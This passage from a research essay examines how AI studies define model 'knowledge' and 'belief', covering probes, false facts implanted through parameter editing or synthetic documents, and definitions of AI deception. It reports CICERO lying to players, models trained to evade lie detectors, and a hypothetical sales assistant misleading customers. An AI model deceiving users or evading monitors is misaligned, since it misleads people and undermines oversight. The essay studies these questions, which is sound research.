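Even a probe that classifies single statements perfectly may not have found knowledge of the fact in question. A model might register that "Sydney" is a doubtful answer without having a better one. Gekhman and colleagues therefore look at all the plausible answers to a question together. Their measure, K, considers every pair of one right and one wrong answer:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

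The score can be external or internal. Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True). Their internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions. A model knows a fact fully if K is 1. It has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if its average K is significantly higher with the internal score than with any external one.

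In one example, researchers asked Gemma 2, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but a BMW engine has the same name. There were two right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four wrong ones, making eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them got three pairs correct, ranking by P(True) got five, and ranking by the probe got all eight. By this last, internal measure, Gemma knew the answer fully, although it gave a 76% probability to writing "BMW" and didn't write "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts.

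The full study used about 1,700 questions about book authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered every question 1,000 times, and another language model marked the answers. If the reference answer never came up, the researchers added it to the list of answers.

The probe gave a higher K than any external score for every model and every type of question. The average difference was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best of the external scores, so models were better at recognising right answers than at producing them. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

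K does not depend on confidence. For the Volvo question, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 0.465 probability of being correct, "Volvo" 0.080, and "BMW Group" 0.065. The ranking was perfect even though the probe rated every candidate as more likely wrong than right. Most of the definitions that Fierro and colleagues took from philosophers require high confidence, so this would probably not qualify as knowledge under them.

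The probe must also be tested on questions it wasn't trained on. *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) omits this condition from its definition of latent knowledge. On that definition, a model that answers a question wrongly has latent knowledge of the right answer if *some* weighted sum of the activations in *some* layer ranks that answer first. But with thousands of activations and only a few candidate answers, some weighted sum will nearly always rank any given candidate first, including a wrong one. Taken literally, the definition implies that models have latent knowledge of the right answer to almost every question they get wrong. The procedure for finding the weights also starts from the right answer, so it can't discover an answer that researchers don't already have.

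### Counting right answers

Asking a model the same question many times can also reveal information that its usual answer doesn't, without using a probe. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) studied whether Llama 3.1 knew the codes in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of medical abnormalities in which ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251. They sampled 50 answers for each term and credited the model with latent knowledge if at least one was right.

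This test is very easy to pass. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving the right code each time. The chance that it misses 50 times in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so it has about a 64% chance of getting the code right at least once and passing. If researchers ran the test again, they could easily get the opposite result for the same term. Few people would say that a model believes the right code when it gives a wrong one 98% of the time.

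A model is still unlikely to pass this test by chance. The ontology has 18,961 concepts, so a model that picked their codes at random would get at least one right answer in 50 samples only about 0.3% of the time. When Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 800 of the codes, it learned those with latent knowledge after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, and the others after 11.4. Within the first group, it was quicker to learn codes that it had already got right in at least a tenth of the samples. One right answer in 50 therefore seems to reflect a trace of the fact, which further training can strengthen. The same test would be useless for yes-no questions, because a model that guessed at random would almost always pass.

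*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) has separate tests for storing a fact and knowing it. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. The model completes the sentence and answers a question, and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right on either task. A model *knows* the fact if it is right more than half of the time on each of four other questions. Two of these reverse the direction, so a model that can say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club must also be able to say where Oasis played its first gig.

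By these tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts. They could not recall 25% to 33% of the facts unless allowed to reason before answering. Across the 13 models in the study, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but didn't directly know.

Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend heavily on the definition used. A model that gives the right answer 40% of the time, however the question is worded, would almost certainly have latent knowledge by Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's test but would usually fail Calderon and colleagues' test for knowing. Calderon and colleagues also suggest that some knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's activations may be accessible with the right prompt.

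### How much a probe adds

Some probing studies from 2026 report very high scores and check more carefully what those scores mean. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* asked a small Qwen model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and each of the others contained one change that made it invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, but a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96 on forms of argument it had not trained on. The AUC was still 0.90 when the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one.

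In the study, a model knows a verdict to the extent that a linear probe can predict it from the activations. By that measure the small model knew a great deal, but most of it was visible without a probe. The model always favoured "YES" over "NO", but more strongly when the conclusion was valid. The size of this preference alone gave an AUC of 0.89. Moving the cut-off between "YES" and "NO" raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a larger model from the same family, the probe scored 0.99 and the preference 0.98.

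This study weakens the evidence from experiments that compare a probe only with the answers a model writes. When models wrote their answers freely, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The study doesn't refute Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe outperformed both P(True) and the model's written answers. Their questions were about obscure facts, where models may have more trouble getting information from the activations to the output.

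In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's activations as it reads a question to predict whether it will answer correctly. They then tried to predict the same model's success from *another* model's activations on the same question. Overall, this worked about as well, which suggests that the probes were largely detecting how hard a question was.

However, models tend to get the same questions right, which could hide a real difference. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations did about 5% better on factual questions but no better on mathematics. A model therefore seems to carry a little information about its own recall that an outsider can't get from the question.

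High scores also don't guarantee that a method will work on a model trained to defeat it. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that lie detectors that read activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie, and Dingeto trained a model that evaded the recognition test. Some researchers now train a second model, an *activation oracle*, to answer questions about the first model's activations in ordinary language. These oracles can recover facts that the prompt doesn't mention, but *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that further training can leave them with blind spots for particular concepts.

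The table sets out what each study would accept as evidence that a model knows something.

| Study | What goes in | What researchers compute | What counts as knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petroni and colleagues | A sentence with a gap | The word the model puts in the gap | The word is right |
| Kadavath and colleagues, P(True) | A question and a proposed answer | The probability that the model calls the answer true | A matter of degree: right answers get high scores |
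| Kadavath and colleagues, P(IK) | A question | The model's estimate that it will answer correctly | A matter of degree: the estimate is high |
| Burns and colleagues | Yes-no questions answered both ways, without labels | A probe that is consistent and confident | The probe's answer is right |
| Azaria and Mitchell, as tested by Levinstein and Herrmann | Statements labelled true or false | A probe that predicts the labels | The probe is right about new statements, including negated ones |
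| Mallen and colleagues | Prompts that mention Alice or Bob | A probe trained on Alice's prompts and applied to Bob's | The probe tracks the right answer when the output is wrong |
| Gekhman and colleagues | A question with up to about 1,000 candidate answers | The share of right-wrong pairs ranked correctly | A matter of degree: full knowledge if every pair is correct |
| Park and colleagues | A question with candidate answers | A weighted sum of activations for each candidate | Some weighted sum ranks the right answer first, but the output is wrong |
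| Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi | A medical term, 50 times | The number of right codes | At least one is right ("latent knowledge") |
| Calderon and colleagues, "encodes" | The passage that leads up to a fact | The share of right answers on two tasks | More than half on at least one task |
| Calderon and colleagues, "knows" | Four questions about the fact | The share of right answers to each | More than half on all four |
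| *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* | Premises and a conclusion | How well a linear probe predicts validity | A matter of degree: the better the prediction, the more the model knows |
| Ashuach and colleagues | A question, read by two models | How well each model's activations predict whether the first will be right | The first model's own activations predict it better ("privileged knowledge") |

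## Does "knowledge" in these experiments have to be true?

Most of these tests give a model no credit for a false answer, however firmly the model holds it, so they seem to require knowledge to be true, as philosophers do. But "latent knowledge" has two possible readings, and papers don't always specify which one they use. On the *factive* reading, a model has latent knowledge if it has a true piece of information that its answers may not reveal. On the *non-factive* reading, it only has to represent something as true. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia has latent knowledge of the capital only on the non-factive reading.

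In most of these experiments, knowledge has to be true because it is measured against an answer key. Gekhman and colleagues' K compares a model's scores for right and wrong answers. If the model's internal scores put Sydney firmly first as Australia's capital, K shows only that Canberra ranked lower than it should have. A probe trained on labelled statements also ties knowledge to truth, because training rewards it for agreeing with the labels. Contrast-consistent search trains its probe without labels, so the probe could in principle detect that a model takes Sydney to be the capital. But Burns and colleagues scored their probes for accuracy, so a probe that correctly detected a false belief would have been marked wrong.

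P(True) and Yang and colleagues' "model knowledge" are exceptions, since both allow for falsehoods.

An answer key also makes a measure factive only if the key is right. If a key followed the Victorian theory that bad air causes cholera, it would credit a model with knowledge for answering "bad air" and mark it wrong for naming a germ. This problem hardly matters for questions about capital cities, but it matters more for the questions that motivate ELK, where people may be mistaken and have no reliable key.

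### One hundred questions

Suppose researchers ask a model 100 yes-no questions, repeating each one many times in different words. It gives a stable true answer to 80 and a stable false answer to 10, and it wavers on the remaining 10. (These numbers are invented.)

| The model's answer | Questions | Factive reading | Non-factive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and true | 80 | Known | Known |
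| Stable and false | 10 | Not known | Known |
| Not stable | 10 | Not known | Not known |
| **Total known** | | **80** | **90** |

A quiz that asked each question once would probably produce a third figure, about 85, because the model would get the 80 right and perhaps half of those it answers inconsistently. That score would include some lucky guesses.

Now suppose that the model tries to mislead a user by reversing all 90 of its stable answers. If those answers are its beliefs, all 90 reversals are dishonest by Evans and colleagues' definition. Only 80 are dishonest if honesty means not contradicting what one knows, because the other ten answers were false and so were not knowledge. Reversing those ten gives the user true answers, although the model meant them to be false, just as it did with the other 80.

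The factive standard also doesn't apply if the model gives its ten false answers sincerely. The stricter rule, to state only what one knows, would forbid these answers. But it would also forbid the reversed ones, because on the traditional analysis a model that takes a statement to be false doesn't know that it is true, so neither rule distinguishes the sincere answers from the insincere ones.

False beliefs on ten questions in a hundred matter little in a general-knowledge quiz, but they could be concentrated in subjects where they do harm. If the mattress assistant came to believe its own sales pitch, the belief most profitable to the seller would be among those ten.

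### A filter for true beliefs

Von Klinski and colleagues, who tested lie detectors on role-playing models, define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's *default belief*, the stance the ordinary helpful assistant consistently takes when it has no incentive to lie. A model playing a flat-earther therefore lies when it says the Earth is flat, even though the statement suits the character. The researchers chose this definition for safety reasons, since the user reads the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for writing it.

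To check the default belief, they told the model that it was a helpful assistant and sampled five answers to each question at a temperature of 1, which means the model picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed. They then discarded every question on which the assistant disagreed with the ground truth. They wanted to test whether lie detectors could recover knowledge that the model "demonstrably has" but contradicts in role-play. They switch from "belief" to "knowledge" after removing the false beliefs, so "knowledge" here means true default belief.

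The filter is useful because it makes ignorance an unlikely explanation for a false answer. If all five samples have to be right, a model that guesses at random between yes and no passes one time in 32. Even a model that is right 80% of the time passes only about a third of the time. So if a model passes on the Moon landing and then says, while playing a conspiracy theorist, that the landing took place on a film set, it almost certainly had the right answer available.

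The filter can't show whether a lie detector reads the model's beliefs or the facts. Imagine two perfect instruments. A "truth reader" always reports the true answer, and a "belief reader" always reports the model's stable answer. On the questions from the example, they would score as follows:

| Test | Truth reader | Belief reader |
|---|---|---|
| 90 stable answers, scored against the ground truth | 100% | 89% |
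| 90 stable answers, scored against the model's own view | 89% | 100% |
| 80 answers that pass the filter, scored either way | 100% | 100% |

With the filter, the two instruments are indistinguishable, but without it, scoring against the ground truth counts the belief reader's correct readings of the ten false beliefs as errors. The truth reader would be a poor lie detector on those beliefs. It would flag the model's sincere mistakes as lies and miss cases where the model tried to mislead someone but told the truth by accident.

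Von Klinski and colleagues took other confusions of this kind seriously. They built three further tests in which truth comes apart from something else that a probe might detect:

- *Compliance.* The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]". The right answer breaks the formatting rule and the wrong one obeys it.
- *A character's belief.* The prompt describes someone called Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13.
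- *Likelihood.* The prompt contains examples in which a scoring rule rewards false answers, so the model becomes more likely to answer falsely.

On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance with Llama 3.3, which suggests that they were partly detecting obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe to avoid these confusions. Its AUC was 1 on all three tests, and 0.98 on answers that all followed a role-play prompt. But none of the tests separates truth from the assistant's own false beliefs, because the filter had removed the questions needed to do so. The new probe was also trained on labels for factual correctness. It may well detect the model's beliefs, but a probe that detected factual correctness instead would have got the same scores.

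Sampling has a limitation too, because it can't distinguish a mistaken model from one trained to lie about a subject whenever it comes up. Either could give the same false answer five times. Discarding false answers hides this limitation by removing both cases. That is reasonable in a study of role-play, but a study looking for models that lie consistently would lose the evidence it needs.

### Putting false facts into models

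To test how a detector handles false beliefs, researchers need models whose false beliefs they can identify. One solution is to create those beliefs by putting false information into a model. Two groups have done this, and they describe the result differently.

*Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) is about *knowledge editing*, which changes a few of a model's parameters so that it gives a different answer about one fact. The paper distinguishes knowing a fact from saying it. A model that knows a fact should give the same answer when the wording changes, but one that has only memorised a sentence may not.

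Their method, ROME, treats a layer in the middle of the model as a memory that receives a pattern of activations for a subject and returns a pattern for its properties. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the researchers:

1. find the pattern k\* that the memory receives at the end of the words "Eiffel Tower", averaged over several texts;
2. search for an output pattern v\* that makes the model predict "Rome";
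3. change the layer's parameters W so that k\* now produces v\*, with as little effect as possible on everything else stored there.

The last step is to find new parameters Ŵ that minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*, where K contains the patterns for the existing subjects and V contains the patterns for their properties.

After this edit, the model GPT-J gave directions from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower that included a train to Rome, and placed the tower opposite the Vatican. Meng and colleagues tested thousands of such edits for what they call two hallmarks of knowledge. Generalization means that the edit should hold when the prompt is reworded, and specificity means that the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one for 96% of reworded prompts. The model still preferred the right answer for 75% of prompts about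 neighbouring subjects, compared with 78% before editing. Ordinary further training did almost as well on reworded prompts, at 88%, but the model then preferred the right answer for only 40% of prompts about neighbouring subjects.

Neither hallmark requires truth. Meng and colleagues write of a model with "knowledge of the target counterfactual", which in this example means a model that knows the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, so their use of "knowledge" is plainly non-factive. A later version of the paper replaces "Factual Knowledge" in its title with "Factual Associations". "Associations" doesn't suggest truth, but it doesn't suggest much understanding either, and the later version gives a reason for caution, which is that the edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about Seattle's iconic landmark doesn't change its answer about the Space Needle. A person who changed their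 mind about one would normally change their mind about the other.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models really believe the false facts that researchers put into them. It measures *belief depth*: whether the model applies the fact in related tasks, whether it still holds to the fact under scrutiny and argument, and whether its activations represent the fact the same way they represent true statements.

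The researchers tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3. Some were plausible recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They compared three methods. The first was a persuasive prompt, and the second was AlphaEdit, a 2025 technique that, like ROME, edits parameters directly. The third was *synthetic document finetuning*. In this method, a language model writes 40,000 documents that support the false fact, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers train the target model on them along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

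One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that believed this should use the higher temperature when it writes software for a smart oven and account for it when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given a persuasive prompt or trained on synthetic documents generally passed tests like these, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed. The comparison may be slightly unfair to AlphaEdit, because each false fact came with several paragraphs of background, which the researchers had to break into single-sentence edits.

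Only the false facts taught through synthetic documents held up well under pressure. Slocum and colleagues told models that their training had included something false, asked them to find errors in a text, and had another model argue with them for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, while models trained on the documents usually kept it, and some tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made little difference. One model noted that 350°F was common advice and still settled on 450°F. Models gave up the absurd facts more easily. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

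Questions about these models' implanted facts are the kind that von Klinski and colleagues' filter removes. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted facts. Except for the most absurd facts, the probes mostly classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. The probes reproduced the model's errors, as a probe for belief would, even though their training labels were based on what was actually true. This is the best evidence here that a probe trained on the truth can measure something closer to belief, but it isn't conclusive. The persuasive prompts also led the probes to classify falsehoods as true, and those models often abandoned the claim when challenged. The probes may partly detect what is presented as true in the current conversation.

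A stricter test produced a different result. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to separate true from false, this time using examples that included implanted facts. When tested on facts they hadn't been trained on, the probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed only the most plausible ones, including all the events dated after the model's original training data ended. Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the falsehoods. Their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have detected that.

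In their summary of the work, Slocum and colleagues say that if the probes get the facts right, the model's representations may "know" the truth, and that if the probes are wrong, the model seems to believe the falsehood. A philosopher would use the two verbs the same way. Yet they also call the false facts "implanted knowledge" and contrast them with "genuine knowledge". Like von Klinski and colleagues, they use "know" strictly when they need to distinguish true from false, and use the noun more loosely elsewhere.

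*Belief* may also be too definite a word. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some earlier experiments with synthetic documents, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that anyone can easily check. The model that used the inverse cube law in one setting and rejected it in another fits this description. If the model has no settled view of gravity, what it knows is unclear on the non-factive reading, and researchers would have to specify which settings count.

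### Why a measure of belief has to be accurate

If beliefs can be false, it may seem odd to require a measure of belief to find mostly true ones. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, do require this. They are the two philosophers who tested probes on negated statements, and they propose four standards that a pattern inside a model should meet before anyone calls it a belief:

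- *Accuracy.* The beliefs that researchers read from it are mostly true, on questions where they expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence.* The beliefs fit together. A model that takes the cup to be to the right of the dog should also take the dog to be to the left of the cup.
- *Uniformity.* The same way of reading the pattern works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
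- *Use.* The model relies on the pattern, in the way one relies on a belief, when it works out what to write.

All four criteria for belief are matters of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy mainly because beliefs are supposed to explain why language models perform so well, and true beliefs help a model predict text and answer questions. If a pattern were usually wrong and this made no difference to the model's performance, there would be little point in calling it a belief.

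Researchers considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable rather than true. In some ways this would be fairer, because researchers control what a model reads and could deceive it as thoroughly as Descartes's evil demon could. A deceived model might have very inaccurate beliefs that were reasonable given its evidence. But it is much easier to check whether an answer is true than to work out which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading much of the internet.

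The accuracy standard also resembles the principle of charity, which Donald Davidson and others applied to interpreting people. To connect the words of an unknown language to the world, an interpreter has to start by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. The interpreter may later discover that they are wrong about less obvious things, such as monetary policy.

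Accuracy therefore serves to calibrate the measure, much as one might check a thermometer in ice water before using it elsewhere. It applies to a set of beliefs and doesn't require each one to be true. In the example of 100 questions, a pattern that matched the model's 90 stable answers would be right 89% of the time. That would probably be accurate enough for the ten false readings to count as beliefs too. Herrmann and Levinstein expect researchers to establish a reliable method for true beliefs first, then extend it to systematically false ones.

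They also discuss Harding's (2023) condition that a representation must in principle be able to misrepresent. They consider it redundant for their purposes, since anything that marks statements as true or false could mark one wrongly. By this standard, a measure that could never return a falsehood would not be measuring belief.

Extending a method from true beliefs to false ones depends on the other standards, and the evidence for uniformity is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a study in which the direction in activation space that marks truth seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. The use standard may be more helpful, because researchers can test it by intervening on the model. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, and researchers alter its activations so that the rest of the model treats "umbrellas help keep people dry"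 as false. If it then recommends a newspaper, it was probably relying on that belief. The same test should work for a false belief, since correcting one that the model relies on should generally improve its answers.

### Whether models treat "know" as factive

Researchers can also ask a model directly what it knows, but the answer depends on how the model handles the word "know". *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested this with KaBLE, a set of questions that compares sentences such as "I know that p" and "I believe that p". It found that the 15 models tested had no robust grasp of the fact that knowledge requires truth.

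Suzgun and colleagues' test could not settle every case, and they left unscored the items in which a user claims to know something false. For example, a user might say "I know that Sydney is the capital of Australia" and then ask whether Sydney is the capital. The user's claim implies "yes" and the facts imply "no", so a model can't accept both. Leaving these items unscored is understandable, but they are also where a factive reader of "know" would most clearly have to object.

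The published study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, the study tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. The most recent models were more than 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones, but had difficulty with false beliefs that users introduced with "I believe that". Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes the problem as a failure to acknowledge the user's incorrect beliefs. Someone who sincerely says they believe Sydney is the capital of Australia does believe it, even though it isn't true. A model that denies they believe it because the belief is false is treating "believe" as factive, like "know".

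The models in the study included GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better. The result concerns how models interpret other people's words, so it doesn't show whether the models themselves have knowledge or beliefs. It does suggest that researchers who rely on self-reports should be careful with questions such as "Do you know that p?" or "Do you believe that p?", because the model may misunderstand the verb. Researchers who use P(True) avoid this problem by asking the model only whether an answer is true.

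### A defence of the loose usage

The best defence of using "knowledge" loosely is that researchers need a word for information that a model has stored and can apply in new situations, as opposed to a sentence it can repeat. "Information" is too weak, because even Flint's orbiting rock has plenty of it, and "belief" can suggest doubt or religious conviction. "Knowledge" conveys that the information is well established in the model. Computer scientists have long used the word this way, and they still call something a knowledge base after finding a mistake in it.

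In practice, researchers have to begin with cases where they can check the answers, and Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard reflects this. If a model's stable answers are mostly true, the factive and non-factive readings of "knowledge" will agree about most of them. The difference therefore matters little in a study of how a model stores capital cities, or why it can't always recall them.

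The defence is weaker when researchers use the same results to support claims about honesty. A detector that recovers 80 true answers can find facts a model has and doesn't state. The ten false answers are needed to test whether it can also tell a sincere mistake from a lie. Researchers who filter by ground truth could report how many questions the filter removed, and score the detector on those questions against the model's own stable answers. They could also run it on models with implanted false facts, where they have better grounds for saying what the model's mistaken view is.

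## Does talk of knowledge avoid attributing belief and intent?

Researchers may also prefer "knowledge" because it seems to claim less about the model. They might want to avoid claims about what a model believes or intends, such as the claims that the mattress assistant thinks the mattress is useless for back pain and that it wants the customer to think otherwise. Someone who accuses the assistant of lying is normally making both claims.

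Saying that a model "knows" something seems to attribute neither belief nor intent to it. When people say that a phone knows where it is or that a car knows its door is open, they mean that the machine has received correct information and can use it. Nobody takes them to mean that it has opinions or plans. By the same reasoning, a researcher who finds the right answer in a model's activations could report that the model knows it without deciding whether the model believes anything or meant to deceive anyone.

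Saying that a model "knows" something does avoid attributing intent, but so does saying that it "believes" something. Someone can believe that a mattress is useless without intending to mislead anyone about it. The words that imply intent are "lie", "deceive" and "conceal", and researchers who write about knowledge use them too. In a phrase such as "secret knowledge", the adjective also implies intent.

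### Whether knowing something requires believing it

Most philosophers who study knowledge hold that whoever knows that p also believes that p. With K for "knows" and B for "believes":

K(p) → p and B(p)

If they are right, "the model knows that p" implies that the model believes p, and adds that p is true. Someone who isn't sure that a model has beliefs is therefore not being more cautious by saying that it knows things. This is why the group led by Peter Hase considered "belief" the more cautious word.

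Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing that P*, object that philosophers rarely argue for the claim that knowledge entails belief. Most treat it as obvious and say that there are no convincing counterexamples. The paper offers five and reports that a fair number of ordinary people accept knowledge without belief. Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2013), in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)*, ran four more studies and proposed the conviction account, on which belief requires mental assent but knowledge doesn't. On this account, Radford's quiz contestant has learned the date of Queen Elizabeth's death and so knows it, but he doesn't believe it, because he hasn't accepted it as true. David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer replied that knowledge still entails a dispositional belief, which a person can have without assenting to anything at the time.

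The conviction account would make "knows" the more modest word in one respect, because it wouldn't imply mental assent, which is hard to define for a language model. But the account wouldn't help research on honesty. If the contestant tells the quizmaster that he has no idea when Elizabeth died, he is being honest, even though on this account he knows the date. A detector of denied knowledge would wrongly flag him as a liar. So "knows" avoids attributing belief only if knowledge doesn't include belief, and in that case contradicting what one knows isn't necessarily dishonest, and researchers still have to find out what the speaker believes.

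The conviction account suits researchers who only want to extract information from a model and don't care whether the model was being honest when it failed to provide it.

### Why "knows" comes so easily

In *Knowledge before belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2021) argue that people's ability to attribute knowledge is more basic than their ability to attribute belief. Psychologists had often assumed the opposite, since thinking that someone knows something seems to require thinking that they believe it.

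*Knowledge before belief ascription?* (Rakoczy and Proft, 2022) summarises evidence from children, great apes and adults. Children begin to track who has seen an event at a younger age than they begin to track who has a false belief about it. Many studies suggest that great apes track what others have seen, but there is no convincing evidence that they track what others believe. Adults are quicker to judge what someone knows than what someone believes.

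AI researchers make the same kind of judgement when they say a model knows a fact because it was in the training data or the user pasted it into the conversation. They are tracking what information the model has had access to, which is easier than working out how the model interpreted it.

Rakoczy and Proft accept the evidence but think that only a basic notion of knowledge develops before the concept of belief. It leaves out how a person thinks of what they have seen. Suppose Eve sees Clark Kent enter a house. Whether she knows that Superman is in the house depends on whether she knows that Clark Kent is Superman. Children learn to handle such questions at around age four, when they also learn to handle false beliefs, so Rakoczy and Proft conclude that the mature concept of knowledge develops alongside the concept of belief. What the basic notion leaves out matters a lot for language models,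 because a model that can name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk can't always say where Oasis played its first gig.

Other critics question whether the concept of knowledge comes before that of belief. Rose had already reviewed the psychological evidence in *Belief Is Prior to Knowledge* and concluded that the concept of belief comes first. *There's more to consider than knowledge and belief* (2021) describes cases in which belief seems to come first in children's development. Bender and Gatewood (2021) doubt that knowledge and belief are as distinct as Phillips and colleagues suppose, because culture and language shape the relationship between them.

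Dudley and Kovács argue that people who attribute knowledge may not be attributing a mental state at all. This suggestion would most help a cautious AI researcher, because saying that a phone knows where it is would then be harmless even if taken literally, and the same might be true of a language model.

But the way people attribute knowledge doesn't settle what knowledge is. Gerken, in *Representation and misrepresentation of knowledge*, points out that evidence about whether people represent knowledge or belief first doesn't show which state itself comes first. A child may learn the word "dog" before the word "animal", although every dog is an animal. Nagel (2020), in *The distinctive character of knowledge*, also responding to Phillips and colleagues, still holds that knowledge entails true belief. The psychology may explain why researchers use "knows", but it doesn't show that a model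 can know something without believing it.

### Deception with and without intent

Some researchers have tried to define deception without referring to the speaker's mental states. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, only the listener needs to have beliefs. An AI system can deceive without beliefs or goals of its own, as long as it regularly misleads people and this promotes some outcome connected with its training or function.

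One of their examples is CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. It went offline for ten minutes, and when another player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. By this definition, the reply counts as deception because it fits a pattern of misleading players in ways that help CICERO win, and nobody has to establish what CICERO believed. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title, also defines deception by its effect, as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system.

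But such definitions fail to distinguish lies from sincere mistakes that happen to benefit the speaker. By Park and colleagues' definition, the mattress assistant that has come to believe its own sales pitch is deceiving its customers, and a stick insect is arguably deceptive too. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the stick insect as an example of something well adapted to cause false beliefs without trying to. They are interested in *strategic deception*, which means systematically attempting to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something. A poker player who bluffs is doing this, because the bluff depends on how the player expects the opponent to react.

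Ward and colleagues (2023) kept belief and intention but defined both by behaviour. According to the version in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), a system S deceives a target T about a claim if three things hold:

- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T has a false belief about the claim.
- S does not believe the claim.

In a war game, for example, a weak army defends its position so that the enemy will think it is strong and not attack. To test for intention, researchers suppose that the enemy will not attack, whatever the army does. The weak army would then retreat, which shows that it was defending in order to prevent an attack. Researchers could apply the same test to a program without first deciding whether it has a mind.

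*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying more traditionally, as making a statement that differs from what one believes, intending the listener to accept it as true.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, drop intent and keep belief. Their term is *knowing falsehood*, meaning a statement that the model believes to be false. A model's reply contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts some statement s such that

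Bel(not s | C)

where Bel means that the model believes what follows and C is everything that comes before the reply, including the model's reasoning. They count a model as believing something if at least one of these conditions holds:

- *Contextual evidence.* C contains clear evidence for it, such as a search result that states it.
- *Neutral elicitation.* C contains some pressure to deny it, and the model very probably asserts it once researchers remove the pressure.
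- *Training.* The model did well on training data that it could not have predicted so well without absorbing it.

The first condition is about what the model has had access to. A model could have access to a sentence in a long document but overlook it, or have good reason to distrust it.

This definition doesn't use "knowing" in its strict sense, because a knowing falsehood can be true. The model that takes Sydney to be Australia's capital but says "Canberra" has produced one. The table compares how the four definitions treat that model and the deluded mattress assistant.

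| Definition | What the speaker has to believe | What the speaker has to aim at | Does the deluded assistant's sales pitch count? | Does saying "Canberra" to mislead count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, deception | Nothing | Nothing, but misleading people must serve some outcome other than the truth | Yes | No |
| Ward and colleagues, deception | It does not believe the claim | Influencing the listener's decision | No | No |
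| Ren and colleagues, lying | Something other than what it says | Getting the listener to accept the statement | No | Yes |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, knowing falsehood | That the statement is false | Nothing | No | Yes |

Of the four definitions, only the one from Park and colleagues does not depend on what the speaker believes, and it is the only one under which the sincere assistant is a deceiver. None of the four requires the speaker to know anything in the strict sense.

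### What a speaker implies by asserting something

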